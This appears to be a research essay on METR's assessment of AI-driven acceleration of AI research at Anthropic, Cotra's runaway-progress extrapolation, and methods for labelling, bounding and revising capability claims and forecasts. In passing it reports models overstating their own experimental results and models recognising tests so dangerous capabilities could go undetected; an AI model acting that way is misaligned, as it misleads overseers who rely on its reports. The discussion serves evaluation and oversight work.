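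Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

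So outsiders can check part of the argument and have to trust METR on the rest. METR has a reputation to protect and no fee at stake, which is a reason to trust it. But even complete access would not have settled the matter. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

### The measured rate

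The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

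METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Only the first explanation would clearly mean that 1.9 is an exaggeration.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This judgement also draws on the redacted evidence, so its bounds are wider than those of the 1.9 figure, which is a statistical estimate from one index.

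The benchmark estimate alone doesn't show that the rate had doubled. If we treat the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution around 1.9, the chance that the true ratio is 2 or more is about 40%. That surely makes a doubling plausible, but whether it is enough to "expect" one depends on the definition the policy leaves out.

The length of the comparison period also matters, and commentators described it differently. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) compares the new rate with that of a year earlier, while METR used a 19-month baseline. That baseline includes the arrival of reasoning models, which had already raised the pace across the industry, so the acceleration is in addition to that earlier increase.

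The estimate depends partly on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no change in the rate before or after. An earlier Anthropic system card put the ratio at about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. The internal scores support a continuing acceleration, but outsiders can't reproduce them.

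A one-off jump and a steeper trend can produce the same average growth over a year but imply different growth afterward. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the data well. METR's recent trend is about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier trend of about 15. A slope 1.63 times the earlier one would add about 24 points a year, and the jump could account for the other 5. Projecting the average forward gives 29 points for the next year, but if the jump came from something that won't recur, such as a move to a much larger model, 24 is the better prediction. There are too few models to decide between the two explanations.

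### How much of it AI caused

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps about 80 percent" in Bot Mutiny's summary, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure is redacted.

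If the old rate of progress is set at 1, the new rate is 1.9 and the acceleration is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, other factors caused the remaining 0.18, and the rate without AI would now be 1.18. Progress is then 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. The threshold in Anthropic's policy requires a doubling both by this comparison and relative to the old rate. With AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration, the new rate would have to be about 2.7 times the old one to meet both requirements, which is near the top of METR's interval.

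This calculation is crude because it assumes that the causes add together, and the 80% is a guess. If the pace also rose during the year, the rate in October was above the year's average. Still, the calculation shows that "twice as fast as before" and "twice as fast because of AI" are different claims, and that METR's central figures support the first much better than the second.

An ideal test of the cause would have some researchers work with AI and others without it. METR has tried this with software developers, but it is becoming impractical. Its first experiment, in early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced developers 20% slower. METR began a larger experiment that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also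 cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The developers who refuse to work without AI are probably the ones who gain most from it, so the experiment would understate the benefit. METR also could not reliably measure the time that people spent on a task while running several AI agents at once.

Without an experiment, evaluators have to infer AI's effect on productivity from output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed 8 times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic acknowledges that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put the figure into several standard economic models, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. In every model, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Others at METR disagree.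 AI agents may well write longer code than people would, and the 8-fold figure counts every line, whether or not it is useful.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of the acceleration to AI than METR does. METR had ruled out compute for training the final model as the explanation, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If AI helps them produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by labour's 55% gives 44% for AI's contribution to labour, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

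Tadepalli is right to subtract the gain from the compute if Anthropic would have bought the same amount anyway. But if Anthropic bought it because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused that part of the gain too. The published evidence doesn't settle which is true, and a regulator deciding whether to restrict experiments or the use of AI in research would need to know.

### Cotra's extrapolation

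The most striking forecast based on METR's assessment came from a METR employee who had not worked on it or seen the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already. She then argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. The argument has six steps:

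1. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.
2. AI is the main reason that they still are.
3. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, the algorithms have to improve by more than twice their old rate to double the total. Cotra puts this at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens it to 2 to 3 because of the uncertainty in the earlier steps.
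4. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour gets a boost, the boost has to be the square of the required speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
5. Ideas get harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. To keep up the new pace, the boost has to keep growing, and may now be about 10 times.
6. Better models will speed up researchers further, which will produce better models sooner.

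Anthropic illustrates step 3 with an example in which compute and algorithms each improve by a factor of 3 in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate of progress means a combined factor of 81 in one year. If compute still contributes only a factor of 3, algorithms have to contribute a factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic improvement.

A boost of 10 means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day, where work includes thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. Cotra notes that this is worth more than hiring ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way. Anthropic's staff informally reported a boost of about 12, which she finds surprisingly close to her estimate. But when METR reviewed Anthropic's February survey, it pointed out that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

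The size of the boost depends strongly on the inputs. The table applies steps 3 and 4 to several of the figures above, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. Except in the first row, it assumes that algorithms supplied two-thirds of the old rate of progress. For rows that start from one of METR's figures, it attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI.

| Starting point | Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Boost to labour |
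|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling, with algorithms supplying half of the old progress | 2.0 | 3.0 | 9 |
| Doubling | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6 |
| METR's index estimate, 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 4 |
| METR's all-developer estimate, 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| A rate 3 times the old one, which would not surprise METR | 2.6 | 3.4 | 12 |
| Doubling, with compute for experiments growing as fast as labour | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The boost ranges from 2 to 12, and much of the spread comes from the squaring in step 4. The last row applies Tadepalli's point to Cotra's argument. If Anthropic gave its faster researchers proportionally more compute, their labour did not need a boost of 6 to double the rate of progress. Cotra says her figure of 10 is very uncertain and that substantially more or less is plausible.

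Step 6 is the only step about the future, and it has the least support. If research stays at double its old rate, each year produces what used to take two, but runaway progress requires the rate to keep rising. METR's estimate compares one average rate with another, so it can't show whether the rate was still rising in October. The best published support is METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though failing to find bottlenecks carries less weight than evidence that there are none. According to Mowshowitz, METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks was among the redactions.

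In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop in step 6 into three stages. Better models increase the labour available for research, more labour increases research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's results are strong evidence that the first stage works, since a moderate improvement in the models seems to have produced a lot more labour. For the second stage, the results rule out the view that a compute shortage stops extra labour from helping at all, but the shortage could still appear later. He learns a little about the third stage because some recent gains came from reinforcement learning making progress easier. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, but regards a runaway afterwards as "far from inevitable".

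Forecasters' surprise is some reason to take Cotra's warning seriously. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff had a fourfold boost in Cotra's sense. If METR is right about October, both underestimated how fast things were changing, which shows that forecasts in this area can be too low but not that a much higher forecast is correct.

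### Inventing methods and judging results

Other evidence suggests that AI is still bad at inventing methods, an important part of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI on October 7, 2026, describes a test in which models had to invent a method of training AI. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and its results were compared with those of a recent method devised by people. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the human method, and both overstated their results. Epoch AI then tested two newer models, which did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

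If models can't invent good methods, people still have to, and this limits how much AI can speed them up. Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of her time coming up with ideas and judging results. If AI does everything else instantly, she works five times as fast. To work ten times as fast, she could have spent at most a tenth of her time on the part AI doesn't help with, or about a twentieth if AI makes the rest 20 times faster instead of instant.

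Part of Cotra's argument still holds after this test. Epoch AI measured whether models could do a whole project alone, whereas Cotra's estimate is about people working with AI. A researcher who supplies the idea and has agents run fifty experiments may move much faster than before, even if the agents would never have thought of the idea. She can also work differently, for example by trying many ideas with little effort instead of thinking hard about one. The test also involved a single method and public models, while METR was studying a company with stronger ones. The result is good evidence that those two models could not replace researchers in October. It is much weaker evidence about how fast research was going, and weaker still about the models of 2027, the period step 6 concerns.

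In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They accept that AI may come to automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence, and they expect people and organisations to set the pace at which AI changes the world. METR's estimate is consistent with this gap, because it covers only well-specified tasks. If most of the acceleration is in work that a program can grade, the index could rise at double speed while judgement improves much more slowly. METR's November tests of judgement also showed this gap.

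The usual reply is that AI research is unusually easy to check, because an agent can find out overnight whether a new training method improves the scores. Progress on checkable tasks might therefore be enough to keep the loop going, and better models might then improve at open-ended work too. That is possible, but it assumes that the scores measure what researchers want to improve. Choosing which problem to work on is an open-ended task, and so is noticing that a good score is misleading, which the two models in Epoch AI's test failed to do when they reported their own results.

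Anthropic can test this better than outsiders can because it has training methods it has never published. It could ask its newest internal model to reinvent one and compare the result with what its researchers achieved. A score near 100% of the researchers' result would be strong evidence for the kind of automation that Cotra's last step requires.

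## How to label and bound each claim

Much of the disagreement about Anthropic's research threshold came from words such as "expect", "may" and "plausible", which the company had not tied to a number or a date. Nobody can show that a statement worded this way was wrong. A checkable claim has to state what it is based on and include a bound that fits its likely errors.

### What to state

| Claim | What its author has to state | Bound that fits |
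|---|---|---|
| Observed result | System version, date and protocol | Sampling interval: how far the score might move on similar tasks |
| Estimate of present capability | Intended users, elicitation effort and a range | "At least", "at most", or a range that allows for better elicitation |
| Projection | Starting level, assumed change and its cost | Sensitivity range: the results under different assumptions |
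| Forecast | Deadline, probability and a rule for deciding the outcome | A probability, or an interval with a probability |

The report of an observed result needs enough detail for another team to repeat the test, including who graded the answers. If a language model graded them, Carro and colleagues recommend using one from a different family than the model under test, because models tend to favour their own output. They also warn against confusing the criterion with the metric. For example, the criterion might be "useful advice to a novice" and the metric "share of 50 checklist items that the answer mentions". Readers who see only the metric can't judge whether it was a good choice.

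When evaluators estimate present capability, they should describe their elicitation effort in terms that readers can compare with an attacker's resources. The description should include how many engineers worked on elicitation and for how many weeks, which scaffolds they tried, the largest token budget they used, whether they removed the model's refusals, and how fast the score was still rising at the budget cap.

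A projection should state what the assumed change would cost, since the cost determines who could make it.

"AI will be able to replace junior programmers by 2028" has a deadline but isn't a usable forecast, because two honest people could look at the same evidence in 2028 and disagree about whether it had come true. It needs a rule for deciding the outcome that specifies the test, the passing score, who will run the test, and what happens if nobody runs it.

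### What a sampling interval leaves out

Suppose a model solves 160 of 400 break-in tasks, or 40%. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 400), about 2.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% sampling interval from 35% to 45%. That interval reflects only luck in the choice of tasks, with everything else, including the scaffold, held fixed.

If another team puts the model in a better scaffold, the score might rise by up to 28 points, the largest gap Starace found between scaffolds on office-style tasks. The next table adds a gain of 0 to 28 points to the sampling error.

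| Number of tasks | 95% sampling interval around 40% | Range that also allows for better elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30–50% | 30–77% |
| 400 | 35–45% | 35–73% |
| 1,600 | 38–42% | 38–70% |
| 10,000 | 39–41% | 39–69% |

Using a hundred times as many tasks narrows the sampling interval from about 20 points to 2, but it narrows the wider range only from 47 points to 30. Evaluators who want to know what the model can do would learn more from testing a second scaffold than from adding another thousand tasks. The wider range isn't a 95% interval, because nobody knows the probability of a 28-point gain.

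The gain can also be much larger. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71%. Even if the 5% had come from only 100 tasks, the upper end of its sampling interval would have been about 11%.

One-sided statements are easier to defend. If a model succeeds on 160 of 400 tasks, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that its success rate on such tasks is at least 36%. Poor elicitation doesn't undermine this claim, since a better scaffold can only raise the best available rate. Memorised answers or cheating would undermine it, so evaluators have to check for both. METR likewise put Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", and shortening that to "16 hours" turns a lower bound into an estimate.

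"At most" is much harder to justify, because it also needs the inability argument, which no number of extra tasks can supply.

### Probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has used fixed terms to describe uncertainty for more than two decades. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. The likelihood scale assigns words to ranges of probability, and the confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" depending on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree.

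Reporting both likelihood and confidence is useful because the same probability can rest on strong or weak evidence. The probability that a fair coin lands heads is 50%, and the evidence for that figure is excellent. Someone who knows nothing about a new model might also put the chance that it has a dangerous ability at 50%, but only because they have no evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. They also reserve likelihood words for findings with high or very high confidence, so an author with weak evidence reports the confidence level alone or just describes the evidence.

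Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American intelligence agencies' standard for analytic writing, has a similar scale. It tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
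| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

Intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% probability "likely", but climate scientists do not. A safety report that uses such terms therefore has to state whose definitions it follows and repeat the numbers wherever the terms appear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticizes an IPCC summary for policymakers for leaving out the numbers, even though research has shown that readers translate such words into a wide range of probabilities.

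Experts also interpret the same probability phrase differently. In 1951, a US intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". The officials behind the report had all agreed on that wording, but when one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Readers may also interpret the same word differently depending on how serious the consequences are, according to Mastrandrea and colleagues. This is a serious problem for safety reports, because "unlikely" could mean one thing about a typing error and another about a pandemic. People also react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both figures.

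Probability words may be too imprecise to guide a decision, even for readers who know their definitions. In the earlier example of a dangerous capability, safeguards were justified if the probability was above 5%. The IPCC's "unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 33%, so a reader couldn't tell from that word whether to use the safeguards. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves prefer a specific range, such as 90–95%, when authors have enough information to give one.

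The two scales have also proved hard to apply. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC reports, describes criticism that authors used the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are still unclear. For AI reports, a plain probability and a sentence about the evidence would probably work better than a second set of special terms.

### Scenarios and fan charts

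Some statements about the future should not be assigned a probability. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* defines a scenario as a plausible description of the future that follows from a consistent set of assumptions, and notes that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A climate scenario might assume that the world burns a certain amount of coal. The temperature calculated from that assumption is a projection, and it can be sound even if the world burns less.

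The United Nations' population projections separate scenarios from probabilities. The high and low variants show what would happen if women had, on average, about half a child more or fewer than the medium variant assumes, but not how likely that is. The UN publishes separate probability intervals, which it calculates by simulating many possible futures.

Projections about AI often combine two uncertain claims, such as that thieves will steal a model's weights and that they will then remove its refusals. When one finding depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to assess the two separately. An evaluator could then report a 5% chance of theft within a year and near certainty that thieves would remove the refusals. A single phrase such as "a small risk of misuse after theft" would hide that the doubt is mostly about the theft.

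Central banks have tried both scenarios and probabilities. For decades, the Bank of England published fan charts, which show the most likely path of inflation inside shaded bands that widen with time, each with a stated probability. In 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and advised it to drop the charts. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* quotes his view that they have "weak conceptual foundations" and get little attention from the public.

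The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April went further, setting out three scenarios without a central forecast because war in the Middle East had made energy prices very hard to predict. In his speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's interest-rate committee, says that scenarios alone don't show how likely each outcome is. If there is an odd number of them, people may take the middle one for the Bank's best guess even if it isn't. He suggests giving the public some guidance on probabilities.

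The Bank had also changed two assumptions at once, energy prices and how strongly wages and other prices would respond, so readers couldn't separate their effects. Taylor added the six missing combinations of the three energy paths and three responses. In the first year, energy prices explained most of the difference. An AI developer that projects the combined effect of a better scaffold and a larger token budget should also publish the effect of each alone, since one may cost much more than the other.

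Recorded assumptions also help people work out why a forecast was wrong. Inflation at the end of 2022 was far above the Bank's August 2021 forecast. According to Taylor, much of the error disappears when economists put the actual energy prices and global conditions into the same models. The Bank could do this calculation only because it had recorded its assumptions.

Experiments suggest that Bernanke was too pessimistic about the public. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) compared fan charts with dot plots, box plots, speedometers and plain ranges. The general public and experts both understood fan charts well, and the charts did best at showing the expected path and the uncertainty together. In a second experiment with 1,600 people in the UK, a single number at first influenced expectations slightly more than a fan chart did. But after the forecast turned out wrong,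 people who had seen a fan chart stayed closer to the bank's view. The public consistently underestimated the uncertainty, and fan charts helped correct this. Inflation is a familiar quantity with monthly results, so these findings may carry over only partly to AI capability.

### The *International AI Safety Report 2026*

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is one of the clearer examples in AI safety of separating present capabilities from projections. It came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. One section describes current capabilities, and another describes what capabilities might be by 2030, using four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

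The second section's treatment of long software tasks is a good model. It reports an observed trend, in which the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time doubles every seven months. It then states that *if* the trend continues, AI will complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Because the assumption is explicit, a reader can replace it. Starting from half an hour in December 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives a 40-hour work week in about August 2029. METR's later figure of 3.6 months gives November 2027, if it also holds at an 80% success rate.

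Other sentences present one kind of claim as another. The summary of developments since 2025 states that AI agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that take a programmer about half an hour, based on the same 80% success rate on test tasks. Most people wouldn't call an agent that fails one time in five reliable, and according to the later section, 80% is probably too low for many professional uses. It would have been accurate to write that agents "completed about 80% of half-hour test tasks".

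The executive summary also states that "Current systems lack the capabilities" to escape human control. This claim sets an upper bound on present capability but gives no range and doesn't describe how capabilities were elicited. The next sentence warns that models increasingly recognise tests, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. Both sentences may be true, but the warning weakens the evidence for the claim. A checkable version would name the tests that found no such capability, give their dates, and estimate the chance that they missed it.

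A projection about computing power has a different fault, a missing starting date. In one passage, the compute for the largest training runs grows 125-fold by 2030. In another, it grows about 3,000-fold from "today" if the current trend of fivefold growth a year continues. At that rate, compute grows 125-fold in three years and 3,125-fold in five. The figures may simply start from different years, but readers can't tell without a date for the first.

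Some of the forecasts are close to complete. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that AI would answer 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems correctly by 2027, and 75% by 2030. This forecast has a probability, a year and a test, but it still needs a token budget and an exact date. McFadyen and colleagues found that a tenfold larger token budget added almost 12 points on a small set of FrontierMath problems, and "by 2027" could mean the start or end of the year.

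A forecast of faster research is much harder to judge. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among skilled generalists. There is no agreed measure of six years' progress, so even after the two years were over, the two groups could still disagree about whether this had happened.

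The OECD assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them all plausible and finds little agreement among experts on which is most likely. Leaving out probabilities is defensible when experts disagree that much, but a reader who sees four boxes of equal size may well give each scenario a 25% chance. Publishing the range of experts' probabilities would prevent this without implying that they agree.

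### One paragraph, four claims

Here is an invented paragraph of the sort that appears in safety reports, based on the 400 break-in tasks above:

*Our new model solves 40% of cyber tasks and cannot yet break into well-defended networks. With better training it is likely to improve substantially, and attackers could soon have access to systems at this level.*

The table rewrites it, with further invented details.

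| Label | Rewritten claim | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Observed result | On October 5, 2026, version 2.1 of the model, without refusals, solved 160 of 400 break-in tasks in our standard scaffold, with 10 million tokens and one attempt per task. | 35–45% on similar tasks under the same protocol (95% sampling interval) |
| Present capability | A criminal group with $100 to spend per task could get the model to solve at least 36% of such tasks today, and perhaps many more. Two engineers spent three weeks on elicitation. No task had an active defender. | At least 36% (one-sided 95% limit); up to 73% if a better scaffold adds 28 points |
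| Projection | If someone with the weights spends $200,000 on training the model for break-ins, it will solve 55–70% of the tasks in the same scaffold. | Sensitivity range, from gains of 15 and 30 points on two earlier models; no probability |
| Forecast | By December 31, 2027, a model that anyone can download will solve at least 60% of these tasks under the same protocol. An outside institute will run the test. If it has not done so by March 31, 2028, the forecast is void. | 30% probability |

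The revision drops the claim about well-defended networks because none of the tasks had a defender and the developer had no evidence for it. The original phrase "likely to improve substantially" also omitted that the improvement would cost $200,000 and require the weights. A security team would plan differently for a threat that needs stolen weights than for one that any customer could create.

The new version is several times as long, so a report with hundreds of results can't use it for every one. Evaluators could describe the protocol once for each group of tests and save the full form for claims that decisions about thresholds or safeguards depend on. They should also date each claim so readers can judge whether it may be out of date.

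### The risk of discounting what is coming

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay published by Epoch AI, argues that people who start from present abilities will badly underestimate future ones. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could do, which includes none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text. He also criticizes the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% in ten years. His objection is again that the estimate counted tasks that existing kinds of AI could affect but not those that later systems would learn.

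Erdil bases his forecast for tasks that AI can't yet do on the human brain. He estimates that evolution used at most about 10^45 computing operations to find the brain's learning algorithm, while AI developers had used perhaps 10^30 in total. He assumes developers are equally likely to find an algorithm as good as the brain's during any of the 15 tenfold increases between those totals. Their total would grow about 1,000-fold by 2030, which covers 3 of the 15 increases and gives a 20% chance of finding one by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but thinks the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

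Labels make it harder to treat a measurement of the present as a forecast, which is the error Erdil describes. If he is right, a safety report full of careful measurements could leave its readers less prepared than a speculative one, because they may remember that the model failed and forget the paragraph about next year. But he accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress on tasks that AI already does with some competence.

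His argument does give developers a reason to change how they report failures. A run of scores near zero contains almost no information about when a model will succeed, but a flat line through them looks reassuring. A report should therefore accompany any important claim that a model cannot do a task with a forecast based on other evidence, such as the cost of training data for the task or how quickly models learned similar ones. The forecast should be on the same page as the failure, because many readers won't reach a chapter on the future.

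### Speculation that looks like measurement

The opposite worry is that projections seem more reliable than they are when they appear beside measurements. In the four-claim table, the projected "55–70%" looks as solid as the measured "35–45%", though the projection rests on two earlier models and the measurement on 400 tasks. A journalist may quote either figure without its label.

Erdil's calculation shows how much a precise figure can depend on one choice. He set the upper limit cautiously, at 10^45, because physics rules out more useful computation than that during evolution. If the search ended at 10^36 instead, 1,000-fold growth would cover 3 steps out of 6, and his method would give 50% before the halving. No measurement shows which limit is closer to the truth.

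A developer that published only measurements to avoid the problem would still rely on a forecast to choose its safeguards, and outsiders could no longer criticise that forecast. Taylor makes this point about central banks: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there".

The better remedy is to make a projection only as precise as its evidence allows. Under the levels of precision that Mastrandrea and colleagues describe, authors who know only the direction of a change should state the direction, those who know its rough size can give an order of magnitude, and only those with a quantitative basis or a considered expert judgement should give a range. A developer with results from two earlier models might therefore write "at least 10 points more" instead of "55–70%". The developer should also keep projections out of tables of test scores.

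Deciding how wide to make a forecast's range is harder. Millard (2026) examined the fan charts of NIESR, a British economic research institute, and found that they had not captured the spread of its past errors very well. He still concludes that fan charts based on past errors are useful, though he sees no convincing way to decide how far to skew one towards good or bad outcomes. NIESR has a long record of errors to work from, but AI developers have published few forecasts precise enough to score. For now, the width of their ranges is mostly judgement, and they should label it that way.

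## How to revise claims and score forecasts

METR has published three different time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5, although the model never changed. A reader who sees only the headline numbers could take each revision as news about AI. Anyone who revises a number should therefore give the reason, which is usually one of four:

| Reason | What has changed | What to do with the old number |
|---|---|---|
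| Somebody corrected an error | The analysis | Replace it, along with any trend that used it |
| The test changed | The question | Keep it, but compare it only with other results from the old test |
| Elicitation improved | What testers can get out of the same model | Keep it as a lower bound |
| A newer system arrived | The system | Keep it as the result for the older system |

A higher score shows that the newest systems can do more than their predecessors only if it comes from a newer system. Scores can also change a lot for other reasons. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 99.9% with a different one, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. A chart that plotted the lower score one month and the higher score the next would seem to show a huge advance, even though both scores were for the same system.

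Better elicitation proves an old estimate wrong only if the method was available when the estimate was made. Suppose evaluators double a model's score in August with a scaffold that anyone could have downloaded in January. Their January estimate of present capability was too low, and they should correct it. If somebody invented the scaffold in July, the estimate was right in January but is now out of date.

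### METR's revisions of January and March 2026

METR's January revision had several causes. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. Many of the removed or altered tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring programs or easy ways to cheat, so the new test partly corrected errors in the old one. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the models, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops.

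METR ran some models on the old tasks in both systems, which helps to separate the effects. The table gives time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

For o3, the new software lowered the horizon by 17% and the new tasks then raised it by 55%, so the published horizon rose by 29%. Some of this is random variation between runs. But METR found that o3 and GPT-4o had significantly higher success rates on the old tasks in Vivaria, the old software, perhaps because Vivaria's scaffold suited them better. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was nearly the same with either software.

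The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises estimated growth from about 10-fold to 17-fold a year. The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* gives the rate as about 10-fold, up from about 3-fold before 2024. Most of the difference between that 10-fold figure and the new suite's 17-fold comes from the change of tasks rather than another acceleration. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so follow a slightly different trend.

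The March revision was purely a correction. METR's software had penalized steep curves when it fitted success rates to task lengths, which made every curve a little too shallow. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, success falls to 50% at about 9.9 hours. If the fit wrongly gives 0.55, success falls to 50% at about 11.5 hours, so an 8% error in the slope raises the 50% time horizon by 16%.

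METR reported later that month that removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to make weak models' horizons too short and strong models' horizons too long, so it had also exaggerated how fast horizons were growing. METR therefore had to correct the trend as well as the individual figures.

The strongest models' time horizons remain sensitive to the analysis. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were better than the real ones. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and without them the curve could drop more steeply.

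METR found that most reasonable changes to its method would lower the recent 50% horizons. If METR is confident that its next correction will be downward, it should lower its estimates now, because a good estimate already includes every revision its author expects. But correcting another known problem, by taking account of people's failed attempts as ErnestScribbler did, would raise the horizons.

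METR published old and new results for the same models side by side so that outsiders could see what had changed. However, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had one under the old system, partly because some were no longer available. A chart with all 33 would mix results from two tests, and its author should mark which test each point comes from.

### When a claim expires

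An observed result doesn't expire, but an estimate of present capability does, and its author should state in advance which events will end it.

| Event | What expires | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The stated date passes | The whole estimate, until somebody renews it | The test results behind it |
| A better scaffold appears | "Cannot" and "at most" | "At least" |
| Someone trains the model further | Any claim applied to the new version | Claims about the old version |
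| Access changes, for example through theft of the weights | Claims that relied on safeguards or limited access | Claims about the model without safeguards |
| A more capable model appears | "No available model can" | Most claims about the older model |

An expired claim may still be true, but nobody should rely on it until someone has checked it again, perhaps by repeating a few of the original tests.

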